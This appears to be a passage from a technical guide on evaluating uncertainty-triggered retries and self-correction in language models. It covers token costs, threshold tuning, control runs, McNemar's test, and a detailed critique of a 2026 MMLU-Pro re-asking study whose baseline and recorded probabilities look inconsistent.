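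The number of calls can badly understate the added cost of retrying. The Entropy-Guided Loop makes 31% more calls than a single attempt but costs 72% more. An average retry is therefore about 2.3 times as expensive as a first attempt, presumably because the model also has to read its first response and the report. In Correa and de Matos's timings, however, the retry takes less than half as long as the first response. Another of their tables gives 2–4 seconds for one attempt and at least 6 for the loop, which is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 12%.

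The error can also run in the other direction. Suppose the first attempt is a direct answer of 50 tokens and the retry reasons for 800 tokens on 60% of questions. The average is

50 + 0.60 × 800 = 530 output tokens,

against 800 for a protocol that reasons once on every question. The retry design makes 60% more calls and writes 34% fewer tokens. It stays cheaper in output tokens until it retries about 94% of questions.

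Input tokens reduce the retry design's advantage. If the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the retry design costs 1,600 + 5 × 530 = 4,250 units per question and reasoning once costs 1,000 + 5 × 800 = 5,000, so the saving shrinks to 15%. The delay is also uneven. Most users prefer to wait for 50 tokens instead of 800, but those whose questions trigger a retry wait for 850.

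Retrying when the model is uncertain only makes sense if the first attempt uses few tokens. If the model reasons for 800 tokens on every question and another 800 on the 60% it retries, it averages 1,280 tokens per question, 60% more than reasoning once. This applies to models that don't let users turn reasoning off.

Claims about savings need a stated baseline for the same reason. Zhang's measure counts only the tokens used in second attempts and compares them with the number used when every answer is revised. If each attempt takes 800 tokens and the trigger fires on 60% of questions, that measure gives a 40% saving. When first attempts are counted too, the average falls from 1,600 tokens per question to 1,280, a 20% saving, and there is no saving compared with making only one attempt.

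### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, a tester can run both attempts on every question in a tuning set, sort the questions from least to most certain, and work out what each cut-off would have produced. The table does this for the earlier example of 1,000 questions, with a repair rate of 30%, a breakage rate of 10%, a direct first answer of 50 tokens and an 800-token retry. Each row adds the next 200 questions:

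| Share retried | Repaired in this group | Broken in this group | Final accuracy | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 70.0% | 50 |
| 20% | 36 | 8 | 72.8% | 210 |
| 40% | 24 | 12 | 74.0% | 370 |
| 60% | 15 | 15 | 74.0% | 530 |
| 80% | 9 | 17 | 73.2% | 690 |
| 100% | 6 | 18 | 72.0% | 850 |

The last two columns show how accuracy changes with token use. The first 160 extra tokens per question add 2.8 points of accuracy, and the next 160 add 1.2. Going from 40% to 60% uses another 160 tokens with no gain, and going beyond 60% uses more tokens and lowers accuracy. The best threshold is therefore at 40% or below, depending on how many extra tokens a point of accuracy is worth.

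Where to stop also depends on how bad a broken answer is. Zhang's general formula takes the number of repairs and subtracts λ times the number of breakages, then a term for computation. With λ = 1, repairs and breakages count equally, as in the table. If breaking a right answer is twice as bad as failing to repair a wrong one, λ is 2. The second group of 200 is then worth 24 − 2 × 12 = 0, so the tester should stop at 20%.

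The questions used to set the threshold can't also be used to measure the final score. Suppose a retry fixes 10% of answers and breaks 10%, regardless of the uncertainty signal, and a tester picks the best of all possible thresholds on 200 questions. By chance, fixes will outnumber breakages at some threshold, and the best one will show an average gain of more than two points. On new questions, the gain will average zero. The same bias inflates the top score among 21 equally good models.

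Researchers use different data to choose or study these thresholds. Google chose Gemini's consensus threshold on a validation set. Khalid and colleagues used about 80 GSM8K examples that were not in their test. Li and colleagues studied the effect of their threshold on 100 questions from MATH-500, which was also one of their test sets. DeepConf sets a new threshold for each question from the first 16 chains without using the answer key, so it can't fit the threshold to the right answers.

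Even a threshold set on separate data can trigger second attempts more or less often than intended. Khalid and colleagues set the thresholds for GPT-4.1 and Phi-4 at the 90th percentile of entropy rises on GSM8K, which should trigger a reset on about one turn in ten. Over all five tasks, Phi-4 was reset once every 7 turns and GPT-4.1 once every 38. A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to measure the second-attempt rate again on each new kind of question.

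## Controls that separate a real gain from a prompting effect

A triggered retry usually changes four things at once. The model gets a new prompt, writes more tokens, sees its first answer, and does all this only on questions where it seemed unsure. If accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, any of the four could be responsible, and so could luck. A tester can separate them by running the same model on the same questions under other protocols:

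| Comparison run | What it tests | What it means if the score equals the triggered retry's |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the best available first prompt | The quality of the first prompt | The retry only made up for a weak first prompt |
| Prompt-only control: one attempt with the retry's instructions | The instructions | The instructions produce the gain without a second attempt |
| Retry with neutral wording | Hints that the first answer is wrong | The gain doesn't depend on such hints |
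| Retry without the earlier answer | Sight of the first answer | Solving the question afresh works as well as revising |
| Random retries at the same rate | The uncertainty signal | The signal picks questions no better than chance |
| Retry on every question | Being selective | The trigger saves computation but adds no accuracy |
| Majority vote at equal cost | Extra computation | Plain repetition works as well |

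### Running the comparisons

Suppose the first prompt asks for only an answer letter, and the retry prompt shows the model that letter and asks it to reason step by step before answering again. The prompt-only control asks for step-by-step reasoning in a single attempt at each of the 1,000 questions. If the control scores 74% or more, the tester has found a better prompt but hasn't shown that the model can correct itself. The retry could still be worth using, because it averages 370 output tokens per question, compared with 800 for the control.

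The tester can also use the control's log files to work out how a retry would score if the model didn't see its earlier answer. The tester keeps the direct answers to the 600 questions the model was confident about and takes the control's answers to the other 400. If this mixture scores 74%, seeing the first answer made no difference, but if it scores 76%, seeing it lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model stuck to its mistakes.

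This shortcut fails if the retry's instructions make no sense without an earlier answer, as with "check your answer". *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026), which tests one model revising another's draft, avoids this problem by replacing the draft with a placeholder that has the usual format but no real content. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3% alone, and Gemini Flash scored 87.4% when revising GPT-4o-mini's drafts. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% from the question alone and 90.4% with the placeholder, so the drafts did not improve its score.

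On programming problems, the placeholder was an empty piece of code. It raised the second model's score by 25.9 points in one pair of models and 42.9 in the other, compared with giving that model the question alone. Real drafts from the weaker model led to lower scores than the empty one. A tester who ran only the first attempt and the revision would have credited the draft with a gain that came from the prompt's format. With a single fixed model, a gain can't come from a stronger second model, but it can still come from the format.

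The expected result of random retries follows from two other runs. If r is the share of questions that get a retry,

expected score = first score + r × (score after retrying every question − first score).

In the running example, retrying every question raises accuracy from 70% to 72%, so retrying a random 40% of questions would give 70 + 0.40 × 2 = 70.8%. The trigger therefore accounts for 3.2 of the four points gained. In Zhang's best case for a trigger, Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, retrying every question lowered accuracy. Retrying any random fraction of the questions would have lowered it too, so only the trigger's choice of questions can explain the gain.

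Neutral wording is hard to achieve. "Find the mistake in your answer" implies that there is one. But Zhang's neutral prompt for BoolQ favors keeping the original answer, since it tells the model to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicts it.

To compare the retry with a vote that uses the same number of tokens, the tester calculates how many answers those tokens allow. An average of 370 output tokens is enough for seven direct answers of 50 tokens each. If the first attempt takes 800 tokens, a retry of the same length on 40% of questions adds an average of only 320 tokens per question, which is too few for a vote on every question. The tester can instead draw two more samples on the 200 least certain questions and take a vote on those.

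### The 2023 tests of self-correction

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could improve their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined three such claims and found that each lacked a different control.

Some of the earlier experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, and the process ended as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with this rule and without it:

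| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

If the answer key is used to decide which answers to retry, right answers are never changed, so the score cannot fall and even guessing would look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would correct half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

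The collapse to 41.8% was probably due largely to the wording of the prompt, which told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer. Wording also had a large effect on Llama-2, whose GSM8K score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round when the prompt asked for any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. None of the wordings Huang and colleagues tried produced a gain. Some losses are small, though. They tested GPT-4 on 200 CommonsenseQA questions, so its two-point loss there is four questions.

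Another claim concerned debate, in which copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The original experiment compared three debating copies with a majority vote over three answers, although two rounds of debate produce nine. Huang and colleagues repeated it with GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K, where one answer scored 76.7%:

| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
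|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate was slightly more accurate than a vote over a third as many responses, but 5.2 points less accurate than a vote over the same number. The second round of debate used three more responses per question without improving accuracy.

For the last claim, the missing control was a good first prompt. CommonGen-Hard asks for a coherent text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, and the score is the share of concepts that appear. The Self-Refine paper reported that self-correction raised this score from 44.0% to 67.0%. In a rerun by Huang and colleagues, self-correction used seven model calls and raised it from 53.0% to 61.1%. But the first prompt did not clearly state that the text had to include every concept, whereas the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence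 to the first prompt asking for all of the concepts, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

### What has held for newer models

Later results don't support the broad claim in the earlier paper's title. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, kept the original first prompt but removed leading phrases such as "find problems" from the later prompts and set the temperature to 0. Across six tests, GPT-3.5's score rose from 74.84% to 75.93% and GPT-4's from 89.09% to 89.65%. With the "find problems" wording, the scores fell to 69.07% and 80.52%. Telling the model to look for faults can therefore cause much of the damage from self-correction.

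The gains are small. GPT-3.5 answered 38 more of about 3,500 questions correctly, and 27 of those 38 came from two tests with only about 300 questions in total. One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons also works as a prompt-only control. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it answered without reasoning and 75.92% after a review in which it reasoned. It also scored 75.92% when it reasoned on its first attempt, without a review.

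Stav and colleagues found larger gains with models from 2025 and 2026, especially on logic puzzles, where a second attempt removed an average of 66% of errors. But they compared two or three calls with a single call, and left sampling and majority voting for future work. Extra computation might therefore explain part of the improvement, although the low breakage rate on the puzzles suggests the models were really checking their solutions. In Zhang's tests, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. Whether self-correction helps seems to depend on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt.

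The finding about debate has held up better. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. The average score was 80.4% for one answer, 84.4% for three copies of a model debating over three rounds, and 84.8% for a vote over nine independent answers. Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the copies read each other's answers. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

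Ferreira and colleagues also came close to making the opposite mistake, a test that was unfair to debate. Long debates had exceeded the models' context windows, the maximum amount of text they can take in, and the software gave no warning. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting before they fixed this, and about level with it afterwards.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) treats majority voting as a debate with no rounds, which makes voting a natural control for debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites that paper's conclusion that voting alone accounts for most of debate's apparent gains, and found only a slight average advantage for debate in its own tests. Debate had a clearer advantage in *MADIAVE* (2025), where GPT-4o had to work out attributes that a description only implied. With ten calls each, debate scored 87.91% and voting 86.69%.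 But methods with the same number of calls can use different amounts of compute, as in Ferreira and colleagues' debates, which involved extra reading.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added a control for the content of the other copies' answers. Ten copies of a model answered a question and revised twice before voting. They saw either each other's reasoning, reasoning about unrelated problems, or only their own previous answer. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkward numbers, the results were:

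| Model | One attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |

Qwen's score after debate was more than double its single-answer score, but it scored even higher after reading about problems unrelated to the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that Qwen could still have picked up useful arithmetic or formatting from this text. They attribute the rise over one attempt to the rounds of revision, but the comparison can't establish that because the first column shows a single answer and the other three show votes among ten copies. Comparing those votes with a vote over ten first answers would show how much the revision added.

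### Baselines in reinforcement-learning papers

A weak baseline can also exaggerate the effect of training. Training changes the weights, so the gain isn't a fixed model's, but the error is the same one Huang and colleagues found on CommonGen-Hard. In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported a score for the untrained model that was well below its score in official releases or standard evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a proper test.

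One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, had made the surprising claim that random rewards work almost as well as correct ones. Its figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 started from about 49%. Random rewards added 21.4 points, and correct ones 28.8. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same untrained model:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | The paper's test set-up | Standard test set-up |
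|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 64.3% |
| After training with random rewards | about 70% | unknown |
| After training with rewards for format only | about 65% | unknown |

Against a baseline of 64.3%, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about six points, and the gain from format rewards to about one. A better prompt or a better way of reading the answers could have produced much of the original gain without any training.

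A reader objected in the comments that the right-hand column is incomplete, because a better test set-up might add the same 15 points to the trained models and leave the gains intact. The reader also thought 49% believable, since Qwen's own developers had reported only 55.4%. The bloggers replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH benchmark, not MATH-500, and that two other papers had also found about 64% on MATH-500. They agreed that someone should retest the trained models in the same way, but as far as they knew the weights were not public. The reader then settled on a narrower conclusion, that the papers contained too little evidence for their claims, and the table supports no more than that. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their comparisons set an untrained model with worked examples against a trained model without them, which isn't entirely fair.

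Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested several trained models whose weights were public. They used the same prompts, sampling budget and answer checker for all of them and averaged 32 runs. Some of the results were:

| Trained model and test | Reported score | Score in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
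| STILL-3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B, AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Polaris-7B, AMC 2023 | 89.0% | 93.6% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |

The retest gave a lower score in eight of Tu and colleagues' 14 comparisons and a higher one in six. They warn that some of these differences mix a change of metric with a change of budget. The comparisons also cover only the trained models, so they can't show how much of each gain over the untrained model would remain on retesting. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared the OpenRS models with their untrained versions over repeated runs and found no significant improvement. Tu and colleagues recommend giving both models the same number of samples, plotting accuracy against that number, and using at least three seeds.

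Their paper also raises the possibility that a gain comes from recalling memorized problems, which better prompts and equal budgets can't rule out. Given only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still produced the right final answer to 58% of them. It got none right when given the same portion of the newer AIME 2025 problems. The model had probably seen many of the older problems in training, so a new prompt or a second attempt might raise its score by improving its recall. To check for this, a tester can repeat the comparison on questions published after the model's training.

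### McNemar's test

Two runs on the same questions need a paired test, because the answers are not two independent samples. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which one run is right and the other wrong. Questions that both runs get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about the difference. If the second run repairs b answers and breaks c, the statistic, in the form that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives, is

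χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

The tester compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The resulting p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if each changed result were equally likely to be a repair or a breakage. When few answers change, the tester can calculate that probability exactly, as for coin tosses, which is the version that *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses. Some invented results show how the test behaves:

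| Repaired | Broken | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.00001 |
| 240 | 200 | 40 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.125 (exact version) |

The first row is the running example. The second has the same net gain of 40 repairs, but so many answers changed in both directions that the gain could plausibly be luck. The last row could also be luck, even though it looks like a clear success, because seven fair coin tosses come out at least that lopsided one time in eight.

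A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for a gain, but it does not rule out other explanations. Zhang's second attempt with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 correct ones to wrong, which gives a χ² of about 266 and a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. The difference between the two attempts is real. However, Pushkin and colleagues scored higher in a single attempt, which suggests that the difference is mainly due to a poor protocol in Zhang's first attempt.

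The p-value also depends on the number of questions. On 12,000 questions, 360 repairs and 240 breakages raise accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the p-value is about one in a million. This p-value is valid only if the tester set the trigger's threshold on other questions.

The test is more useful for comparing the retry with a control. Suppose the prompt-only control gets 745 of the 1,000 questions right and the triggered retry gets 740. On 145 questions only one of them is right, the retry on 70 and the control on 75. The p-value is 0.74, compared with 0.00001 when the same retry is tested against the first attempt. The tester therefore no longer has evidence that the second attempt added anything beyond the effect of the instructions. This doesn't prove that the two protocols are equally good, because on 1,000 questions a true difference of about two points either way could easily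 produce this result.

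## A re-asking study on MMLU-Pro, examined step by step

Sun (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Inference* that a triggered retry raised one model's MMLU-Pro score by 23 points. The study includes two of the controls just described, a retry of every question and a prompt-only run, and readers can work out some of the others from its tables. Sun argues that a single greedy attempt systematically underestimates what a fixed model can do, because many errors come from "premature commitment under internal ambiguity" rather than missing knowledge.

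### The method and the reported scores

The model was DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek (2025) had released about two months earlier with public weights. Sun ran it through the company's API with its reasoning mode off, on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers at temperature 0, with no worked examples and an instruction to output only the letter.
2. A program takes the probabilities of the option letters from the API, rescales them to add up to one, and computes their entropy and the top-option probability.
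3. If the entropy is above one threshold or the top-option probability is below another, the model gets the question again. The new prompt includes its earlier answer and a remark that the answer was uncertain.
4. The second answer replaces the first.

| Protocol | Questions retried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0% | 60.72% |
| Triggered retry | 61.06% | 84.03% |
| Retry on every question | 100% | 84.35% |
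| Prompt-only control | – | below 60.72%, exact score not given |

The trigger selected 7,347 questions for a second attempt, which corrected 2,912 wrong answers and made 107 right ones wrong. These were 69% of the wrong answers and 3.4% of the right answers among the questions retried. Of the eight results from Zhang and from Stav and colleagues compared earlier, only the one on logic puzzles had a better ratio of corrections to new errors. McNemar's test gives a χ² of 2,604, which is too large to attribute to chance.

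Sun concludes that the model already had the knowledge and that the second prompt helped draw it out. The accuracy figures are consistent with each other, because the four groups of retried questions add up to 7,347 and the repairs and breakages account for the whole change in the score.

### What the trigger adds

The triggered retry achieved 98.6% of the gain from retrying everything. Sun takes this as evidence that the model's uncertainty is the key signal, "not the volume of re-asking". But a trigger that fires on 61% of questions would capture a lot of the gain even if it chose them blindly. Random retries at the same rate would be expected to reach

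60.72 + 0.6106 × (84.35 − 60.72) = 75.15%.

So retrying a random 61% of the questions would yield about 14 of the 23 points, and the trigger's choice of questions adds about nine. That is a large gain for a trigger at an equal number of calls. In Zhang's best case, selective revision added five points over keeping every first answer.

Part of the nine points comes from retrying more often in the subjects where a retry helps most. The trigger fired on 99% of history questions but only 25% of business questions, and retrying could raise the history score far more. If a tester kept each subject's retry rate but picked the questions within it at random, the expected score would be about 79%, calculated by multiplying each subject's gain by its retry rate. This figure is approximate because Sun gives gains by subject only for the triggered retry. On that estimate, nearly four of the nine points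 come from retrying the right subjects and a little over five from picking the right questions within them.

The trigger flagged 89% of the model's wrong first answers and 43% of its right ones, which gives a rough AUROC of 0.73. The model appeared confident in the other 510 wrong answers, so it never made a second attempt at those questions.

Sun also tried 16 pairs of thresholds. Only three retry rates came out, and averaging the runs at each rate gives:

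| Questions retried | Number of runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 52.80% | 2 | 83.7% |
| 61.06% | 10 | 84.1% |
| 76.31% | 4 | 84.2% |

Retrying more than 61% of the questions adds almost nothing to the score. The ten runs in the middle row must have retried the same questions, since loosening a threshold can only add questions and the total stayed the same. Their scores still ranged from 84.04% to 84.25%, a difference of about 25 questions, even though the temperature was 0. Retrying every question instead of only the triggered ones changed the score by only 38 questions, so that difference may also be mostly noise.

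Sun chose the range of thresholds after seeing which answers to the same test questions were right, and acknowledges that a stricter study would set the thresholds on separate data. This choice hardly matters here, because all 16 runs scored within 0.7 points of each other.

### The first attempt was unusually poor

The first problem is that the 60.72% is far below an earlier result for DeepSeek-V3.2. LG AI Research (2026) tested the model the month before, also with reasoning mode off, and reported 84.6% in its *K-EXAONE Technical Report*. Sun calls the 60.72% in line with expectations for a strong model on hard questions. LG's standard multiple-choice prompt has no worked examples, only instructions to think step by step and put the letter on the last line.

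One ordinary attempt therefore scored as well as Sun's two attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different prompts and possibly different temperatures and token limits, but they tested the same weights. Greedy decoding and sampling have usually differed by only a few points on multiple-choice questions, far less than 24.

The other models in the study fit this reading. Sun ran the same procedure on two Qwen3 models and on DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode on (the "Reasoner"), then used the original set-up on the older and easier MMLU. LG AI Research lists the published scores below. It measured the first itself and took the other two from the developers.

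| Model and test | First attempt | After triggered retry | Gain in points | Published score, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MMLU-Pro | 60.72% | 84.03% | 23.31 | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, MMLU-Pro | 75.99% | 78.70% | 2.71 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 81.44% | 82.58% | 1.14 | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 76.37% | 77.25% | 0.88 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MMLU | 91.13% | 91.18% | 0.05 | – |

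The larger Qwen model started within two points of its published score, and the retry added about one point. DeepSeek-V3.2 started 24 points below its published score, and the retry added 23. On MMLU the gain was seven questions out of 14,042.

Sun suggests instead that the Qwen models may have seen MMLU-Pro during training and so had little left to gain, while the DeepSeek models probably hadn't. The study doesn't test this. The explanation also doesn't account for the 84.6%, because a model that needs a second attempt to reach 84% shouldn't reach it on the first.

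The scores by subject are stranger still. For comparison, the last column gives the results of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much weaker model from 2024, which Wang and colleagues tested with worked examples and written reasoning:

| Subject | Questions retried | First attempt | After triggered retry | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 99.5% | 14.4% | 74.5% | 56.9% |
| Law | 98.4% | 16.3% | 66.3% | 39.9% |
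| Psychology | 80.1% | 40.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| Mathematics | 54.6% | 57.3% | 92.8% | 54.0% |
| Engineering | 58.8% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 43.6% |
| Physics | 38.0% | 77.3% | 89.0% | 49.6% |

DeepSeek's first attempt beat Llama's by about 30 points in physics and engineering but trailed it by more than 40 in history, where it scored not far above the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. Law and history make up 12% of the test but account for 28% of the net gain from re-asking. DeepSeek scores 91% on MMLU, which covers both subjects, so it probably knew much more history than its first attempt showed.

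Several things could have produced these scores:

- **The model didn't reason.** The first prompt asked for the letter alone, and GPT-4o lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro when it answered directly. A loss of 24 points for DeepSeek would be large but not absurd. However, written reasoning helps most with calculation, so its absence should have hurt physics more than history.
- **The script couldn't read many answers.** A bare "C", exactly what the first prompt asked for, fails both of the standard MMLU-Pro script's searches, so the script would pick an option at random. If the model obeyed in law and history but wrote out its working in physics, the scores would look much like these.
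- **Something was wrong with the questions in certain subjects,** such as missing or reordered options in the first prompt. The retry would have had to repair the fault.

Suppose readable first answers are right as often as the final ones and random picks are right 10% of the time. The second explanation would then require about 89% of the law responses and 93% of the history responses to be unreadable, but only about 32% of all responses. Those shares are possible if the model's style depends on the subject. But Sun doesn't describe the rule for reading the first answers in enough detail to confirm this explanation, and the causes could also have acted together.

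In each case the two protocols show an elicitation gap of about 23 points, and Sun is right that the first protocol badly understates what the model can do. The LG AI Research result suggests that the low score came from that particular first attempt, and that a single zero-shot attempt can do well with a better prompt.

Sun describes the method as cheaper than asking for a chain of thought on every question. It makes more calls, 1.61 per question instead of one, but it could still use fewer output tokens. If the first answers really were single letters and each retry was as long as an ordinary step-by-step answer, the method would write about 39% fewer tokens for nearly the same accuracy. That would be a good reason to use it, but Sun reports no token counts.

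### The recorded probabilities don't look like a model's

The following is inference from the published tables, not something Sun reports. It concerns the uncertainty signal, and it begins with a coincidence in the averages for questions that the model answered correctly:

| Average for right answers | First attempt | After triggered retry |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.844456 | 0.940312 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.844456 | 0.940312 |
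| Brier score | 0.446196 | 0.460776 |
| 1 minus top-option probability | 0.446196 | 0.460776 |

Negative log-likelihood is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct option. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Each pair matches to six digits, and so do the standard deviations.

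Real probabilities don't behave like this. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and two other options 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, the negative log-likelihood is 0.36, the Brier score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, and 1 minus the top-option probability is 0.30.

Entropy is a weighted average of −ln p over the options, and when the model is right, the correct option has the smallest −ln p of all. The entropy therefore can't be lower than the negative log-likelihood, and the two are equal only if every option with any probability at all has the same probability. The Brier score leads to the same condition, because

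Brier score = 1 − 2p_top + Σᵢ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − p_top,

again with equality only when the probability is spread evenly over some number of letters, k. Since neither inequality can go the other way on any single question, the averages can match only if practically every question matches. (The argument assumes that the model's answer was the letter with the highest recorded probability, or tied for it.)

So the numbers used for the trigger seem to have been 1 for one letter, ½ each for two letters, ⅓ each for three, and so on. A language model almost never produces exact ties like these.

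The threshold runs provide an independent check. If the probability is always spread evenly over k letters, the entropy is ln k and the top-option probability is 1/k, so each can take only a few values. The retry rate should then stay constant as a threshold moves between those values and jump when it crosses one.

That is what happened. With the entropy threshold at 1.1 or 1.3 nats, moving the probability threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 passes ⅓, and the rate jumps from 52.80% to 61.06%. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.5 changes nothing, although with ordinary probabilities some of 12,032 questions would surely fall in that range. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 takes in the questions at exactly ½, and the rate jumps to 76.31%. The entropy threshold has a jump of its own between 0.9 and 1.1, where it passes ln 3, or 1.099. All 16 runs fit this pattern, and the differences between the rates show how many questions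 had each value of k:

| Letters sharing the probability | Entropy (nats) | Top-option probability | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 23.69% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 15.25% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 8.26% |
| 4 or more | at least 1.39 | at most 0.25 | 52.80% |

The overall averages are also consistent with this. The questions in the last row would need to average between five and six letters, by either measure, to produce the reported mean entropy of 1.1282 and mean top-option probability of 0.4342.

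The probabilities may be even because of how they were recorded, but this is a guess. The API can return the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and Sun requested all 20. A program that recorded which option letters were on that list, but lost their individual probabilities, would produce exactly this kind of data.

The trigger would then have been a retry whenever the letter count was three or more. The count still separated right from wrong first answers, so the nine-point gain over random retries stands. But it may have reflected the form of the response, such as a bare letter instead of worked reasoning, as much as the model's uncertainty. The thresholds in nats would then be of little use to anyone working with real probabilities.

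The uncertainty after the second attempt also looks too high to come from a model's own probabilities. When Sun retried every question, accuracy rose by 24 points, but mean entropy increased slightly, from 1.1282 to 1.1651, and the mean top-option probability was only 0.4463. Fu and colleagues found that after correct reasoning a model usually gives its answer letter a probability above 99%.

### Two sets of thresholds, and the Reasoner's figures

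Sun gives the main setting as an entropy threshold of 0.8 nats and a probability threshold of 0.6, with 61.06% of questions retried. The four threshold runs with the same probability threshold all retried 76.31%. Two of them used entropy thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, so a run at 0.8 must also retry 76.31%, not 61.06%.

Elsewhere, Sun gives the main experiment's thresholds as 1.3 nats and 0.4. The run with that pair did retry 61.06%, but it scored 84.25%, not 84.03%. In the paper's conclusion, the extra gain from retrying everything is 0.10 points, which fits 84.25%, but in the results section it is 0.32 points, which fits 84.03%. The paper probably mixes figures from two runs.

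The error is most likely in the thresholds, since the detailed counts of repairs and breakages all correspond to a 61.06% retry rate. If the true rate were 76.31%, random retries would reach 78.8% and the trigger's contribution would fall from nine points to about five.

The Reasoner's figures have a more basic problem. Its mean top-option probability on the first attempt was 0.7546. Entropy is never below −ln of the top-option probability, and the same bound holds for averages over many questions, so the mean entropy had to be at least −ln 0.7546, or 0.28. The reported mean is 0.2456, so the two averages can't both come from genuine probability distributions.

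They could arise if the program recorded zeros whenever it found no answer letter. A top-option probability of zero would also trigger a retry. Responses cut off by the 4,000-token limit are a plausible source. DeepSeek explains in its guide to the Reasoner that the limit includes the chain of thought and is 32,000 by default. A tight limit would help explain why the Reasoner's first attempt scored nine points below its published result.

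According to the same DeepSeek guide, requests for log probabilities return an error, so it is unclear how Sun obtained any for this model. But the guide may describe an older version, since it lists function calling as unsupported and V3.2 can use tools while reasoning.

### The prompt-only control

Sun uses the prompt-only control to show that better instructions can't explain the gain. The model gets one attempt, with the retry's instructions placed before the question. The prompt starts with a description of the task, followed by the sentence "Your last output had high entropy, indicating uncertainty." The remaining instructions are to discard that answer, work the problem out from first principles, think step by step and finish with "The answer is (X)".

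The control prompt refers to a last output, but there wasn't one. A model might ignore the false statement, but it might also apologise for a mistake it never made, or look for an answer to discard. The control therefore adds both useful instructions and a confusing premise, so a low score can't show which one mattered. Ning and colleagues avoided this problem by using a placeholder in place of the earlier draft.

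The missing score makes the result harder to interpret. A score of 60% would mean the instructions had almost no effect, while 30% would suggest that the run had failed. Sun concludes that the result "rules out" a general effect of step-by-step prompting. Yet LG AI Research asked the same model to think step by step, without the false premise, and got 84.6% in one attempt. If both results are correct, either the false premise lowered the score by more than 20 points or something else went wrong in the control, perhaps in how the script read the answers.

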